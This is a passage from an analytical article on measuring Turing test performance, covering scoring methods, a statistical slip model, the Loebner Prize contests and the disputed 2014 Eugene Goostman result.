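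Survival times share the main weakness of the fooling rate, because suspicious readers will judge everyone to be a machine early on, including people. The remedy is again to compare the bots with the human speakers. Survival times also assume that judges will eventually detect the machine, which was reasonable for the chatbots of 2020 but is much less so now. If judges never detect a machine in most of its conversations, there is no typical detection time to report. Longer conversations may not help much. Zhang and colleagues found only slight changes in judges' accuracy as transcripts grew longer, including in a small set with 48 entries.

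### Absolute and relative criteria

An experimenter still needs a criterion for judging the score. *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* (Giunti, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. An absolute criterion is a fixed level the machine must reach, such as a 50% win rate. A relative criterion measures how close the machine comes to human performance.

Write p(M) for the probability that judges take the machine for human, and p(H) for the probability that they take a human for human. An absolute criterion then has the form p(M) ≥ c, with c set at 0.3 or 0.5, for example. The relative score is a ratio:

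relative score = p(M) ÷ p(H) in a two-party test

relative score = p(M) ÷ 0.5 in a three-party test

If judges in a two-party test call a machine human in 50% of conversations and call people human in 75%, the machine has reached 50/75, or 67%, of the human level. In a three-party test, a machine indistinguishable from a person would win 50% of its games, so a machine that wins 30% has reached 30/50, or 60%, of the human level.

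Giunti's statistical model treats both test formats as Bernoulli experiments, which are series of trials with two possible outcomes and a fixed probability, like tosses of a possibly biased coin. In a three-party test, a judge who labels the machine as the human also labels the person as the machine. The machine's and the person's probabilities of being judged human therefore always add up to 1, and they can only be equal at one half. In a two-party test, the verdict on a machine in one conversation doesn't constrain the verdict on a person in another, so the experimenter has to estimate both probabilities, and they can be equal at any value.

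Real judges don't fit the model exactly. In the 2023 experiment by Jones and Bergen, judges became more accurate as they played more games, so the probability of a correct verdict wasn't fixed.

Giunti developed this analysis in response to a study by Restrepo Echavarría (2025), who put GPT-4 through ten three-party tests with different judges and human witnesses. The judges identified the machine in nine of them. They said they recognised it because its answers were more intelligent than the person's. Restrepo Echavarría concluded that GPT-4 fails the Turing test, and put the probability of getting such a result by guessing at less than 1%. The probability of exactly nine right answers is 10 in 1,024, or just under 1%, but the usual calculation is for nine or more, which gives 1.1%.

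Giunti disputes the conclusion, objecting to rigid criteria and limited data. The dispute is partly about which standard to use. Ten games are enough to show that these judges weren't guessing, so GPT-4 missed the 50% standard in this setting. It might still meet the 30% standard, because a machine with a true win rate of 30% would win at most one of ten games about 15% of the time. The observed win rate of 10% is a very rough estimate, and GPT-4 might have done better with a prompt that made it seem less clever.

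Relative scores are appealing because they take account of how judges treat people. In the 2024 experiment, judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and people human 67% of the time, so GPT-4 scores 54/67, or 0.81. ELIZA, which they called human 22% of the time, scores 22/67, or 0.33. But the score changes if it is based on how often judges answered "machine". They called people machines 33% of the time and GPT-4 a machine 46% of the time, which gives GPT-4 a score of 33/46, or 0.72. Both ratios equal 1 when judges treat humans and machines alike, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer either one as the measure of how close GPT-4 came to matching people.

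### The Minimum Intelligent Signal Test

Chris McKinstry also objected that the Turing test is all or nothing, and wanted a version that "admits degrees". His *Minimum Intelligent Signal Test* (1997) replaces conversation with a large number of unrelated questions, which the machine can answer only with yes or no.

Łupkowski and Jurowska (2019), in *The Minimum Intelligent Signal Test (MIST)*, describe a four-step procedure. The experimenter collects questions that people can answer easily, such as "Is Napoleon dead?", with about half the answers yes and half no. The machine answers them in random order. A judge or a program then marks each answer as consistent or inconsistent with human intelligence, and the score is the share of consistent answers. A machine that answers at random, or always says yes, gets about 50%. Because the answers are limited to yes or no, the machine can't give the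 evasive replies that help chatbots in conversation.

McKinstry defines a machine as intelligent if its score differs statistically from that of a random system, and as having the intelligence of an average human if its score doesn't differ statistically from an average person's. Both definitions depend on sample size, as does the rule that judges must do no better than chance, so the percentage is more informative than either label. With 50 questions, a machine needs 66% to count as intelligent, but with the million McKinstry hoped to collect, 50.1% would be enough. A machine could also qualify as having average human intelligence simply because the test was short.

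McKinstry expected the questions to be hard for computers because they draw on common sense. He especially liked the kind that French had proposed to expose anything that had not lived a human life, such as how well the name "Flugly" would suit a film star or a teddy bear. But Łupkowski and Jurowska point to a simple program by Peter Turney that answers such questions by statistical analysis of search-engine results. On a scale from 1 to 10, it rated Flugly 1 as a name for a Hollywood actress and 10 for a teddy bear, much as French had predicted people would.

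The scoring was also supposed to avoid problems with judges. Łupkowski and Jurowska had 137 people answer 50 of the questions and 126 others judge answers that supposedly came from a computer. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.79 among the people answering but only 0.05 among the judges, who started to quibble. For example, one judge pointed out that a roommate's cat called Napoleon was alive.

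This comparison probably exaggerates how much the judges disagreed. They rated each answer on a five-point scale, while the other group chose between yes and no. Fleiss' kappa normally counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as different answers, so judges who broadly shared a view could still get a low value. Automatic marking against an answer key would avoid such disagreements, but it wouldn't fix the more basic limitation that each question stands alone. A machine could answer every question correctly and still be unable to follow up a remark or remember what someone said a minute earlier.

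### Two machines, seven scores

An invented example shows how far the conversational scores can diverge. Machines A and B take part in separate experiments. In each, judges hold 100 two-party conversations with the machine and 100 with people. A's judges are trusting and answer "human" after 95 of the conversations with people and 70 of those with A. B's judges are suspicious and answer "human" after only 50 of the conversations with people and 30 of those with B.

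Judges who called A human were 60% confident on average, and those who called it a machine were 90% confident. Judges who called B human were 80% confident, and those who called it a machine were 60% confident. Of the 30 judges who identified A as a machine, 24 did so within three exchanges, compared with 10 of the 70 who identified B. Each machine also played 100 three-party games. A won 21 and B won 36, as the formula for d′ predicts.

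If the same judges had met both machines and the same people, the fooling rate, relative score, detectability and d′ would all have ranked the machines in the same order, because the human figure would have been the same for both. The measures disagree here because the panels differ, as they usually do when results come from separate publications. A's fooling rate of 70% is less impressive than it looks, because its judges also called nearly all the people human. The relative score favours A only when it is calculated from "human" verdicts. Calculated from "machine" verdicts, it is 5/30, or 0.17, for A and 50/70, or 0.71, for B.

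| Score | How it is computed | Machine A | Machine B | Better imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate | "Human" verdicts on the machine ÷ all verdicts on it | 70% | 30% | A |
| Relative score | Machine's fooling rate ÷ share of people called human | 0.74 | 0.60 | A |
| Confidence-weighted fooling rate | Confidence behind "human" verdicts ÷ confidence behind all verdicts | 0.61 | 0.36 | A |
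| Survival | Share of conversations with no detection in the first three exchanges | 76% | 90% | B |
| Detectability (lower is better) | ½ (p(H\|H) + p(M\|M)) | 0.625 | 0.600 | B |
| d′ (nearer 0 is better) | z(p(H\|H)) − z(fooling rate) | 1.12 | 0.52 | B |
| Win rate (nearer 50% is better) | Three-party games won ÷ games played | 21% | 36% | B |

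## Why a share of fooled judges is not a share of the distance

Journalists often treat these scores as distances. At a contest in 2008, none of the five programs reached the threshold of fooling 30% of the judges, but Strickland (2008), in *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short*, reported that several "came quite close to that threshold". The Conversation made a similar comparison in the headline *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence*. Calling a score "close" is harmless if it only means that one number is near another, but it is a mistake to conclude that most of the work toward human-level conversation is done.

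Calculating a share of a distance requires a starting point, an end point and equal steps between them, and the win rate has only the end point. A machine that wins 30% of its three-party games could be placed 30% of the way to the goal if the goal is 100%, 60% by the relative score (30 divided by 50), or 26% if only the points above ELIZA's 23% count (7 out of 27), but none of these figures is right.

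### Where the scale starts

A program as simple as ELIZA can score above zero partly for reasons that have little to do with conversational ability. One is guessing. If 46% of judges picked at random and all the others identified ELIZA as the machine, it would win 23% of its games without convincing anyone. Jones and Bergen also found that many judges deliberately picked ELIZA as the human because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to, for example because it seemed sarcastic or rude.

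A machine that scores zero may still have some conversational ability. Jones and Bergen point out that a language model without instructions would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting that it is an AI. It could fool no judges and still hold a far better conversation than ELIZA.

The Celsius scale has a similar problem. Its zero is the freezing point of water, not the absence of heat, so 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C. But its degrees are equal, so a room at 15 °C is halfway from 10 °C to 20 °C. ELIZA's win rate would be a less stable starting point for measuring a machine's progress, because it changes with the experiment. ELIZA won only 17% of the games in a 15-minute version, and from that starting point a machine at 30% would be about 40% of the way to 50%, instead of 26%.

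### Where the scale ends

In a three-party test, the end point is 50%, and a higher score is a different result, not further progress in the same direction.

Researchers disagree about what a higher score means. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* treats it as a sign that the experimenters made a mistake. Jones and Bergen think the machine matched the judges' idea of a human better than the real humans did. The second explanation is more convincing, because people differ in how human they seem in a short chat, and a machine could seem more human than most of them.

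*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) shows how this can happen without any judges. Its version of the Turing test draws one answer from a model and one from a person in an economic experiment, and the answer more typical of people wins. Suppose 60% of people give answer A, 30% give B and 10% give C. A model that reproduces this spread will win 50% of the comparisons, counting ties as half. A model that always answers A will win 70%, although it has lost all the variety in human answers. If the goal is to behave as people do, the model at 70% is further from it than the model at 50%.

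Conversation is more complicated than a choice between three answers, but the same thing could happen there. A machine that always poses as a typical young internet user might beat most individual people without being able to imitate the range of people a judge could meet.

### Whether the steps are equal

*Test Scaling and Value Added* (2012) explains that on a school test, a rise from 15 to 20 correct answers need not represent the same gain as a rise from 25 to 30, because some questions are harder than others. Judges also differ in how hard they are to fool. A machine may gain its first few points by fooling people who aren't paying attention, and later ones only by fooling people who are suspicious and know what to ask.

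A simple model shows how uneven the steps could be. It is an illustration and not a description of how real judges behave. Assume that each exchange has the same probability q of exposing the machine. A judge who sees a slip always identifies the machine, and a judge who sees none guesses. The machine gets through one exchange with probability 1 − q, and through n exchanges with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. It wins half of the games in which it gets through them all:

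win rate = ½(1 − q)ⁿ

The conversations in the five-minute games that Jones and Bergen ran had a median of 8 messages, and those in the 15-minute games had 22. Using these as the values of n gives the following results:

| Chance of a slip per exchange (q) | Win rate after 8 exchanges | Win rate after 22 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 5% |
| 5% | 33% | 16% |
| 2.5% | 41% | 29% |
| 0.25% | 49% | 47% |

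About half of the messages came from the judge, so 8 exchanges is too many for a typical five-minute conversation. Using 4 would have nearly the same effect as halving every q.

In the 8-exchange column, the machine gains 12 points when its developers first halve the slip rate and 8 points when they halve it again. To gain another 8 points, they have to cut slips to a tenth of that rate. The same four machines' scores are spaced differently in the longer games, where a machine that slips in 10% of exchanges almost always loses, much as Hayes and Ford expected. A machine with a 5% slip rate scores 33% or 16% depending only on when the experimenter ends the game.

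Whether the last few points before 50% are the hardest depends on how one measures the work. The machine at 41% started at 22% and is heading for 49%, so it has covered 70% of the distance in points. Its slip rate has fallen from 10% to 2.5% on the way to 0.25%, so it has eliminated 77% of the slips it needs to. But if each halving of the slip rate takes about the same effort, it has made two of the 5.3 halvings it needs, or 38%. On that scale, a perfect machine would be infinitely far away, because no number of halvings reduces the slip rate to zero.

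Halvings seem the more realistic unit, since developers can presumably fix common faults first, which leaves rare and varied ones. However, the win rates provide no evidence for this. Converting them to d′ makes the final gains look easy, because the rise from 41% to 49% lowers d′ by only 0.29, while the rise from 22% to 33% lowers it by about 0.50.

Statisticians have methods for turning counts into a scale with equal steps. *Observations are Always Ordinal; Measurements, however, Must be Interval* recommends the Rasch model, which estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of test questions together. An experimenter could treat machines as the test-takers and judges as the questions, with judges who are harder to fool counting as harder questions. This might produce a better scale than the raw win rate, but only if the data fit the model, and checking that would require many games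 with the same judges.

### Different measures of the same improvement

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues provides data on how much the apparent distance depends on the observer. They gave more than 3,800 people a short story and two answers to a question about it, one by a person and the other by GPT-4 or GPT-5. Some had to pick the human answer and others the AI answer. The researchers also trained a simple statistical classifier to tell the two kinds of answer apart using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors.

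For people who had to pick the human answer, d′ fell from 1.10 with GPT-4 to 0.27 with GPT-5, closing three quarters of the gap. For people who had to pick the AI answer, it fell from 1.36 to 0.77, closing 43% of the gap. The classifier's accuracy dropped only from 98% to 93%, about an eighth of the way to guessing. As a judge, GPT-5 told its own answers from human ones with a d′ of about 2.

The human judges did worse partly because they still paid a lot of attention to length. GPT-4's answers had been noticeably longer than people's, but GPT-5's weren't. Some of the newer model's apparent progress may come from judges looking for the previous model's faults. These were single written answers, and the models had no explicit instruction to imitate people, so the figures don't apply directly to conversation. But they support Hayes and Ford's suspicion that a cleverer judge might find differences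 that others miss.

### Where the slip model fails

The model's assumption that slips are independent is probably wrong. A machine with a suitable style is likely to keep it, and a judge who accepts that style in the second message will probably accept it in the tenth. Each further exchange then adds less risk than the model predicts. The model also predicts that judges improve steadily with more messages, but Jones and Bergen found no sign that judges' accuracy in the 15-minute games depended on the number of messages.

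*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) let judges take as long as they liked, and game length also did not predict accuracy. This is weaker evidence against the model, because judges who noticed a slip early could stop early, which would hide any benefit of talking for longer. Also, 36 of the 37 judges who questioned the machine identified it, so accuracy could hardly vary.

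Many judges also don't try to provoke a slip. In the five-minute games, 61% included small talk about things like daily activities or jobs, and only 12% included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. So q depends on the judge's questions as well as on the machine.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same mathematics to AI agents, suggesting that on long tasks they have a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord later concluded from further data that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. But the same paper explains that averaging over tasks with different constant rates can also make the rate appear to fall.

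This applies to judges too. Suppose half of them have a 10% chance of exposing the machine in each exchange, and the other half have only a 1% chance. The machine wins 34% of games with 8 exchanges and about 23% of games with 22. If all judges were equally sharp and the machine won the same 34% of the short games, it would win only 17% of the long ones. With the mixed panel, most of the sharp judges catch the machine early, so the later exchanges are mostly with the less sharp ones. The machine therefore seems harder to expose as the conversation continues, although each judge's chance of exposing it in any exchange stays the same.

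The model also can't produce a win rate above 50%, because only the machine can slip. Allowing people to seem mechanical as well solves this problem. If the human witness has a probability h of doing so in each exchange, and the judge guesses whenever both witnesses or neither have aroused suspicion, the formula becomes

win rate = ½[1 + (1 − q)ⁿ − (1 − h)ⁿ]

A machine that slips in 5% of exchanges wins 33% of 8-exchange games against a person who never seems mechanical. It wins 50% against someone who seems mechanical in 5% of exchanges, and 62% against someone who seems mechanical in 10%. This version fits the high scores of recent models better but makes the win rate even less useful as a measure of distance, since the same machine can gain 29 points from a change in its human opponent.

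### Averages that hide differences among judges

Suppose 30 judges each play ten games against a machine, and the machine wins 100 of the 300 games. Its win rate is 33% whether it fooled every judge about a third of the time or fooled ten judges every time and the other twenty never.

A machine with a 33% win rate could be one repair away from the 50% mark or several years away, depending on which case applies. In the first case, the machine has weaknesses that any judge might find but often misses. In the second, twenty judges can reliably catch it, perhaps because they all know to ask a single question that exposes it. If the developer fixed that one fault and left those judges guessing, the win rate would rise from 33% to 67%.

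GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% could mean that nearly all judges were somewhat inclined to choose it, or that about three quarters of them would always choose it and the rest never would. The five-minute games by Jones and Bergen can't distinguish these two cases, because each judge faced a different AI system in each of their four games. The truth is probably somewhere in between.

Kabbach traces this kind of averaging to nineteenth-century astronomy, where observers combined several measurements of a star to cancel out their errors. The method works well if judges are all trying to measure the same thing and differ only by accident, but badly if some of them know how to catch the machine and others don't, because their disagreement is useful information.

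### Raising the score without getting closer

A higher score may also come from methods that don't lead to the goal. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1994) imagines an annual prize for human-powered flight founded in 1492. The first winner has big springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the wing in a year, so all the competitors build bigger springs for the next contest. After 25 years, the head of the prize committee announces that there has been little progress. Meanwhile, Leonardo da Vinci has been studying anatomy and the flight of birds, which will matter in the long run but doesn't help anyone jump higher.

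In Shieber's example, bigger springs raise the score without bringing flight any closer, and Leonardo's research makes progress toward flight that the score doesn't reflect. Shieber also mentions a similar comparison by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in which someone trying to reach the moon by climbing a tree could report steady progress all the way to the top.

Evasion is the chatbot's equivalent of springs. In the slip model, q can fall because the machine understands more, or because it gives the judge fewer chances to see what it doesn't understand. Shieber describes a contest program whose declared topic was "whimsical conversation", so irrelevant replies counted as whimsy rather than mistakes. An earlier program, PARRY, played a paranoid patient, from whom psychiatrists expected evasive answers. Weizenbaum mocked this approach by proposing a model of an autistic patient who never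 responds, which would run on a typewriter with no computer attached. His joke depends on a crude stereotype of autism, but it correctly implies that an imitation of someone who says nothing can be perfect without any conversational ability.

Scientific American makes the same complaint about Eugene Goostman, saying that the way to win is mostly to avoid answering questions. *The flawed Turing test* connects the problem to Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. An ordinary measurement of conversation might incidentally capture understanding, but once developers aim at the score itself, they have a reason to look for easier ways to raise it.

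Modern language models have less need to dodge questions, but style still matters a lot. In the five-minute games, judges most often cited the witnesses' language (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%) to explain their verdicts. One of the more accurate reasons for calling a witness human was that the witness didn't know something. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making human-like mistakes, not by showing how much they knew.

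Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks can't be the whole explanation, because to reach 50% a machine must seem more human than half of the real people it competes against. This is reasonable, since slang and typing errors wouldn't help a program that couldn't follow what the judge was saying. But it only shows that a machine needs a certain amount of ability before style can make the difference. It gives no reason to think that the 37 points GPT-4.5 gained from its persona prompt reflect an equal gain in ability.

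### What the score is good for

The win rate is still useful for ranking machines under fixed conditions, although the size of the gaps between their scores isn't meaningful. If two systems both score below 50% with the same kinds of judges and human opponents, the same instructions and the same time limit, the one with the higher score is probably the better imitator. The slip model supports this ranking because fewer slips mean a higher score for any fixed number of exchanges.

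*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) uses "Turing Scores" to rank AI models within a chosen group. Each model tries to tell whether it is dealing with itself or with another member of the group, and its score combines how well it does this with how often it fools the others. The paper compares these scores to the Elo ratings of chess players. Like an Elo rating, a model's score depends on who else is in the group, and it doesn't measure what share of the distance to human ability the model has covered.

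Temtsin and colleagues also think the imitation game could be valuable for monitoring the progress of language models. Their example is an experiment in which ELIZA did better than recent chatbots. This is an awkward choice because, although it shows that the game can rank programs, it also shows that the ranking may be weak evidence of which program is more capable outside the game.

Shares of fooled judges are comparable only if the test conditions stay fixed. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* also reports results from its simple and demanding tests for Llama 3.2, with only one billion parameters, when prompted to behave like a person. In the simple test, a single two-minute chat, the model fooled 23 of 41 judges (56%). The demanding test lasted five minutes and added a second chat with a human and a bonus for correct answers, and there the model fooled only 9 of 31 (29%). A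 reader who compared these figures without reading the methods might think the model had become much worse.

Experimenters also need enough games to detect an improvement. In the slip model, cutting slips from 2.5% to 0.25% raises the win rate from 41% to 49%. An experimenter would need nearly 600 games with each version of the machine to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt played 254 five-minute games, more than any other system in that experiment. That is enough to distinguish it from ELIZA, but with so few games experimenters could easily miss a tenfold reduction in slips.

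## Chatbot contests and the 30 per cent mark

For more than twenty years, the best-known Turing test scores came from public contests between chatbots. The longest-running, the Loebner Prize, took place every year from 1991 to 2019. Its sponsor, Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, promised $100,000 to the first program to pass a full Turing test and a much smaller annual prize to the most human-like entrant. He insisted that the contest be held every year and that someone win each time. He wrote in *Why a Loebner Prize* that he expected the contest to advance AI and to "serve as a tool to measure the state of the art".

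A test repeated every year could show whether chatbots were improving, but the organisers kept changing the test and in some years recorded no scores.

### The first contest

The first contest took place at the Computer Museum in Boston in November 1991. Zimmer (1992) explained in Discover magazine that no program could then handle a free-ranging discussion, so the organisers gave each witness a single topic, such as dry martinis or Shakespeare. They also told the judges to talk naturally and avoid "trickery or guile". The ten judges had answered a newspaper advertisement and had no special expertise in computer science. Equipment faults kept out two human witnesses, leaving six programs and two people, and cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to seven.

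Each judge ranked all eight witnesses from least to most human-like, then drew a line to separate the supposed machines from the supposed people. The average rank alone decided the prize, but the line is more informative, because a ranking always has a winner, however poor the entrants are.

On average, the judges ranked both people above all six programs, but five of the ten judges classified the winner, Joseph Weintraub's "whimsical conversation" program, as human. Two made the same mistake about a program that discussed relationships, and one about a simulated seven-year-old. No judge took the other three programs for people, so judges were wrong in 8 of their 60 verdicts on programs (13%).

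The rules probably raised that figure. The organisers had told the judges that at least two witnesses were human and at least two were programs. Since only two people took part, a judge who mistook a person for a program had to classify a program as human. Shieber, a referee at the contest, reports that its director, the psychologist Robert Epstein, replied that the instructions could have forced this mistake in only two cases. But two cases would be a quarter of all the mistakes in the programs' favour.

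People drew opposite conclusions from the result. One newspaper headline called the test a breakthrough in artificial intelligence, while Epstein said that "little progress has been made in the last twenty-five years" (since ELIZA). Shieber rejected both views because he thought the field's real progress consisted of many small results that no single program had yet combined.

### Shieber's critique and Loebner's replies

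Shieber compared the contest unfavourably with the Kremer Prize, which a British engineer set up in 1959 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure of eight. The *Gossamer Condor* won it in 1977. Shieber thinks the prize worked because it had a clear purpose and a task just beyond existing technology. It also paid nothing for the best attempt if no one completed the task. Open conversation was far beyond the technology of 1991, so Loebner's organisers had to make the task easier.

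Restricting the topic worked poorly. A judge asked the witness whose topic was Shakespeare why people called Mario Cuomo, the governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson". The referees couldn't easily decide whether the question was about Shakespeare, and answering it takes knowledge of politics. The ban on trickery did help the programs, but by keeping judges from exposing their weaknesses. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program. Weintraub suggested two methods that the rules prohibited: typing gibberish to see if the program repeated it later, and then asking the same question several times.

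Shieber also argued more generally that any test of behaviour easy enough for the programs of the day would reward tricks. He pointed to the Message Understanding Conferences, where systems financed by the US military competed to process text. Over several years, entrants had moved toward simpler methods such as spotting keywords. He proposed instead an occasional prize for important ideas, with experts choosing the winner. That might have been better for research, but it wouldn't have measured progress either.

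In reply to Shieber's story about inventors who build ever bigger springs instead of wings, Loebner argued that an annual prize gives people time for long-term work, since there will always be another contest. He added that better springs would have been useful in themselves, citing Mozart's complaint of a sore backside after travelling to Vienna by coach in 1781.

The second reply is funny, but it amounts to admitting that the by-products might have nothing to do with flight. The first overlooks the contest's incentives, which rewarded Weintraub for repeating his strategy. He won again in 1992 with a new topic, "men vs. women", and by 1995 he had won four of the five contests. Loebner also said that entrants were competing with one another, not with an ideal program. This is a sensible way to run a prize, but it undermines his claim that the contest measured the state of the art, especially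 as nearly all the entrants in 1991 were amateurs.

In a reply to critics published by Salon (2003), Loebner made the more modest claim that the Turing test is one measure of intelligence. Dennett, who chaired the first prize committee, had not expected the contest to teach people much about AI for a long time, but thought it might teach them something about social psychology. In his foreword to Epstein's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008), he credits the contests with "important and unanticipated observations". Dennett's defence is better than Loebner's, because the contests can teach us about people even when a judge is badly fooled.

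### Scores that don't form a series

The early records are incomplete. Education Week (1994) reports only that programs had fooled "several judges" in 1992. Teacher Magazine's *Answers* (1994) gives the 1993 ranking and mentions that one judge rated the winner above two of the five people, but it doesn't give the number of judges who took the program for a human.

The organisers dropped the restriction on topics in 1995. By 2003, according to ZDNet's *Bots fail to live up to Turing Test*, nine judges were spending five minutes with each of ten programs and two people. From 2004, judges instead questioned a program and a person side by side for more than twenty minutes. Scores fell, and Shah and Warwick (2009), in *Emotion in the Turing Test*, called this a "downward trend for machines". But Shah (2009) attributes the lower scores directly to the new format, so they need not mean that chatbots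 were getting worse.

Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah ran the 2008 contest at the University of Reading and cut the conversations to five minutes, partly because they felt machines weren't ready for twenty. A program called Elbot fooled 3 of 12 judges. Smithsonian's *Man or Computer?* describes this as the closest programs had come to Turing's 30%, although Weintraub's program had fooled half its judges 17 years earlier.

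In 2010 the conversations grew to 25 minutes. The winner, Suzette, fooled one judge, and Slashdot's *Chatbot Suzette Wins 20th Annual Loebner Prize* (2010) attributes this to a vague and confusing human witness. The table also includes three events outside the Loebner Prize, because people often quote their scores alongside Loebner scores.

| Event | Format | Judges | Result for the leading program |
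|---|---|---|---|
| Loebner 1991 | One witness at a time, one topic, about 7 minutes | 10 | 5 judges fooled (50%) |
| Loebner 2003 | One witness at a time, any topic, 5 minutes | 9 | At least one rating of "probably a human" |
| Loebner 2007 | Two witnesses, over 20 minutes | 4 | No scores recorded |
| Loebner 2008 | Two witnesses, 5 minutes | 12 | 3 judges fooled (25%) |
| Loebner 2010 | Two witnesses, 25 minutes | Not reported | 1 judge fooled |
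| Guwahati 2011 | Votes from judges and audience | 1,334 votes | 59.3% "human" |
| Bletchley Park 2012 | Both formats, 5 minutes | 30 | 29% |
| Royal Society 2014 | Two witnesses, 5 minutes, "unsure" allowed | 30 | 33% |

These figures don't show a trend. *The Turing test is more than mere theatre* (Shah, 2016) reports that a program called Cleverbot scored 59.3% in Guwahati, India. Three years later, Cleverbot scored 7% at the Royal Society. The versions may have differed, but the program is unlikely to have lost nearly nine tenths of its conversational ability in that time.

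The later Loebner contests moved further from the Turing test. In November 2014, all four judges ranked a program called Rose first among the finalists, which shows that Rose beat its rivals but not that it seemed human. For the 2018 contest, the organisers chose finalists by marking programs' answers to set questions. In Martin's *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts*, one program received 2 points for answering a greeting politely but none for replying "really, tell me more" when asked to consent to a recording. In 2019, the contest's last year, members of the public chatted with programs they knew to be programs, and there were no human witnesses.

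### Eugene Goostman and the 33%

Vladimir Veselov and two other programmers began developing Eugene Goostman in Saint Petersburg in 2001. The program posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine, who had a guinea pig and wrote imperfect English. In the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), Veselov explains that they chose this character because he could claim to know anything, but his age made it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything".

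Goostman won the 2012 event at Bletchley Park with a score of 29%. On 6 and 7 June 2014, it competed in another contest run by Warwick and Shah, at the Royal Society in London. Each of 30 judges played five five-minute games, each time questioning a person and one of five programs side by side, so every judge met Goostman once. The University of Reading then announced that Goostman had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human and had passed the Turing test, "an historic milestone". Computer Weekly's *Turing Test 2014 marks historic milestone in artificial intelligence* (2014) reported that a third of the judges had believed they were chatting with a 13-year-old boy. Even an Imperial College London article disputing the pass repeated that Goostman had convinced ten judges it was a real person.

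The full results, which Warwick and Shah published a year later, contradict all three accounts. Only six judges labelled Goostman human, and the other four were unsure. Of those six, only two are on record as taking it for a teenager, and one of the two thought it was a girl. The same 30 games produce very different scores depending on what counts as a success:

| What counts as a success for Goostman | Judges | Score |
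|---|---|---|
| Any wrong or "unsure" verdict on either witness | 13 | 43% |
| Any verdict on Goostman except "machine" | 10 | 33% |
| Goostman labelled human | 6 | 20% |
| Goostman labelled human and the person labelled machine | 2 | 7% |

Warwick and Shah prefer the second row, which they call strict because it is stricter than the first. But the university announced the third row, and by that count Goostman missed the 30% mark. Shah (2017) recalls sending many emails pleading against the use of the "unsure" score, and says the media backlash proved her right.

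The last row is closest to a win in a proper three-party test, but it understates Goostman's performance because seven judges gave both witnesses the same label. If those seven had tossed a coin, and a judge who was unsure about Goostman but labelled the person a machine had picked Goostman as the human, Goostman would have won about 6.5 of the 30 games, or 22%. ELIZA later won 23% in Jones and Bergen's experiment. The judges and conditions were different, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little reason to call Goostman's result a milestone.

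Counting "unsure" verdicts also rewarded a program that wasn't working. *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) describes a game in which Cleverbot sent no messages, apparently because of a technical fault. The judge marked it "unsure", which counted towards its score. Cleverbot's 7% amounts to two judges out of 30, so this game accounted for half its score. The organisers, Warwick and Shah, accept that a machine could pass the test by staying silent, even if it were switched off.

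### A difference of one or two judges

Warwick and Shah also saw "a steady improvement in the best machine's performance" from 2008 to 2014, based on scores of 25%, 29% and 33%, but these scores are very uncertain. The first comes from only 12 judges and has a statistical uncertainty range of about 9% to 53%, while the range for the 2014 score is 19% to 51%. A program that really fooled a quarter of judges would fool ten or more out of 30 about one time in five.

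The middle score, from 2012, is hard to interpret. *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* (Shah, 2014) gives it as 29.17% of the judges, but that is impossible with 30 judges, since eight would be 26.7% and nine would be 30%. It matches 7 out of 24, so the organisers must have left some judges out or counted something else. The 2012 event also mixed two-party tests with the harder three-party ones, while the 2014 score came only from three-party games, so comparing the two scores may understate Goostman's improvement. On the other hand, Elbot, which won in 2008 with 25%, scored 27% in 2014.

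### How to avoid answering a question

The transcripts show how Goostman gained its ten points. In all ten conversations it asked about the judge's job or home, and in four it used the same sentence, "And I forgot to ask you where you are from". When one judge asked what it had eaten for breakfast, the program complained about "the third degree", refused to answer and asked about her occupation. She said she was an actress and writer. Goostman offered to read her books if they weren't too tedious, and her next messages were about its rudeness. She labelled Goostman human and the woman in the other conversation a machine.

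Some replies depended on little more than a keyword or a punctuation mark. When a judge claimed to live in "a prison of abstractions", Goostman asked to hear more about Prison and said he liked to learn about different places. Another judge wrote "greeting!" and Goostman told them to calm down. When the same judge then mentioned working in a curry stall, Goostman asked them not to shout. Both of this judge's messages ended with an exclamation mark, which probably triggered the replies.

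Jokes were useful because a judge couldn't check them. When asked to describe itself, Goostman said it was a son of Rockefeller and had arrived by limousine. When asked about Jim Carrey's films, it called the actor a robot and vowed to defeat such "talking trash-cans".

All these techniques use up time without exposing gaps in the program's knowledge. Judges had five minutes in total to question both witnesses, and one judge, the computer scientist Luke Hunsberger, estimated that this allowed only four or five exchanges with each. If two of those are about the judge's home town, only two or three remain for finding a question that the program can't handle.

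Warwick and Shah add that Goostman often seemed livelier than the people, many of whom gave short and rather dull answers. They also point out that most of the ten transcripts don't reveal the details of its character. It gave its age in only one of them and named Ukraine in two others. So its youth can't have excused many of its mistakes, although its foreign-sounding English may have.

The judges could have done more to expose Goostman. One of them asked the human witness how many left hands she had, the kind of question that might have caught Goostman, but never asked Goostman the same thing. The woman answered with a joke, and the judge labelled her a machine.

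### The rebuttal and the defence

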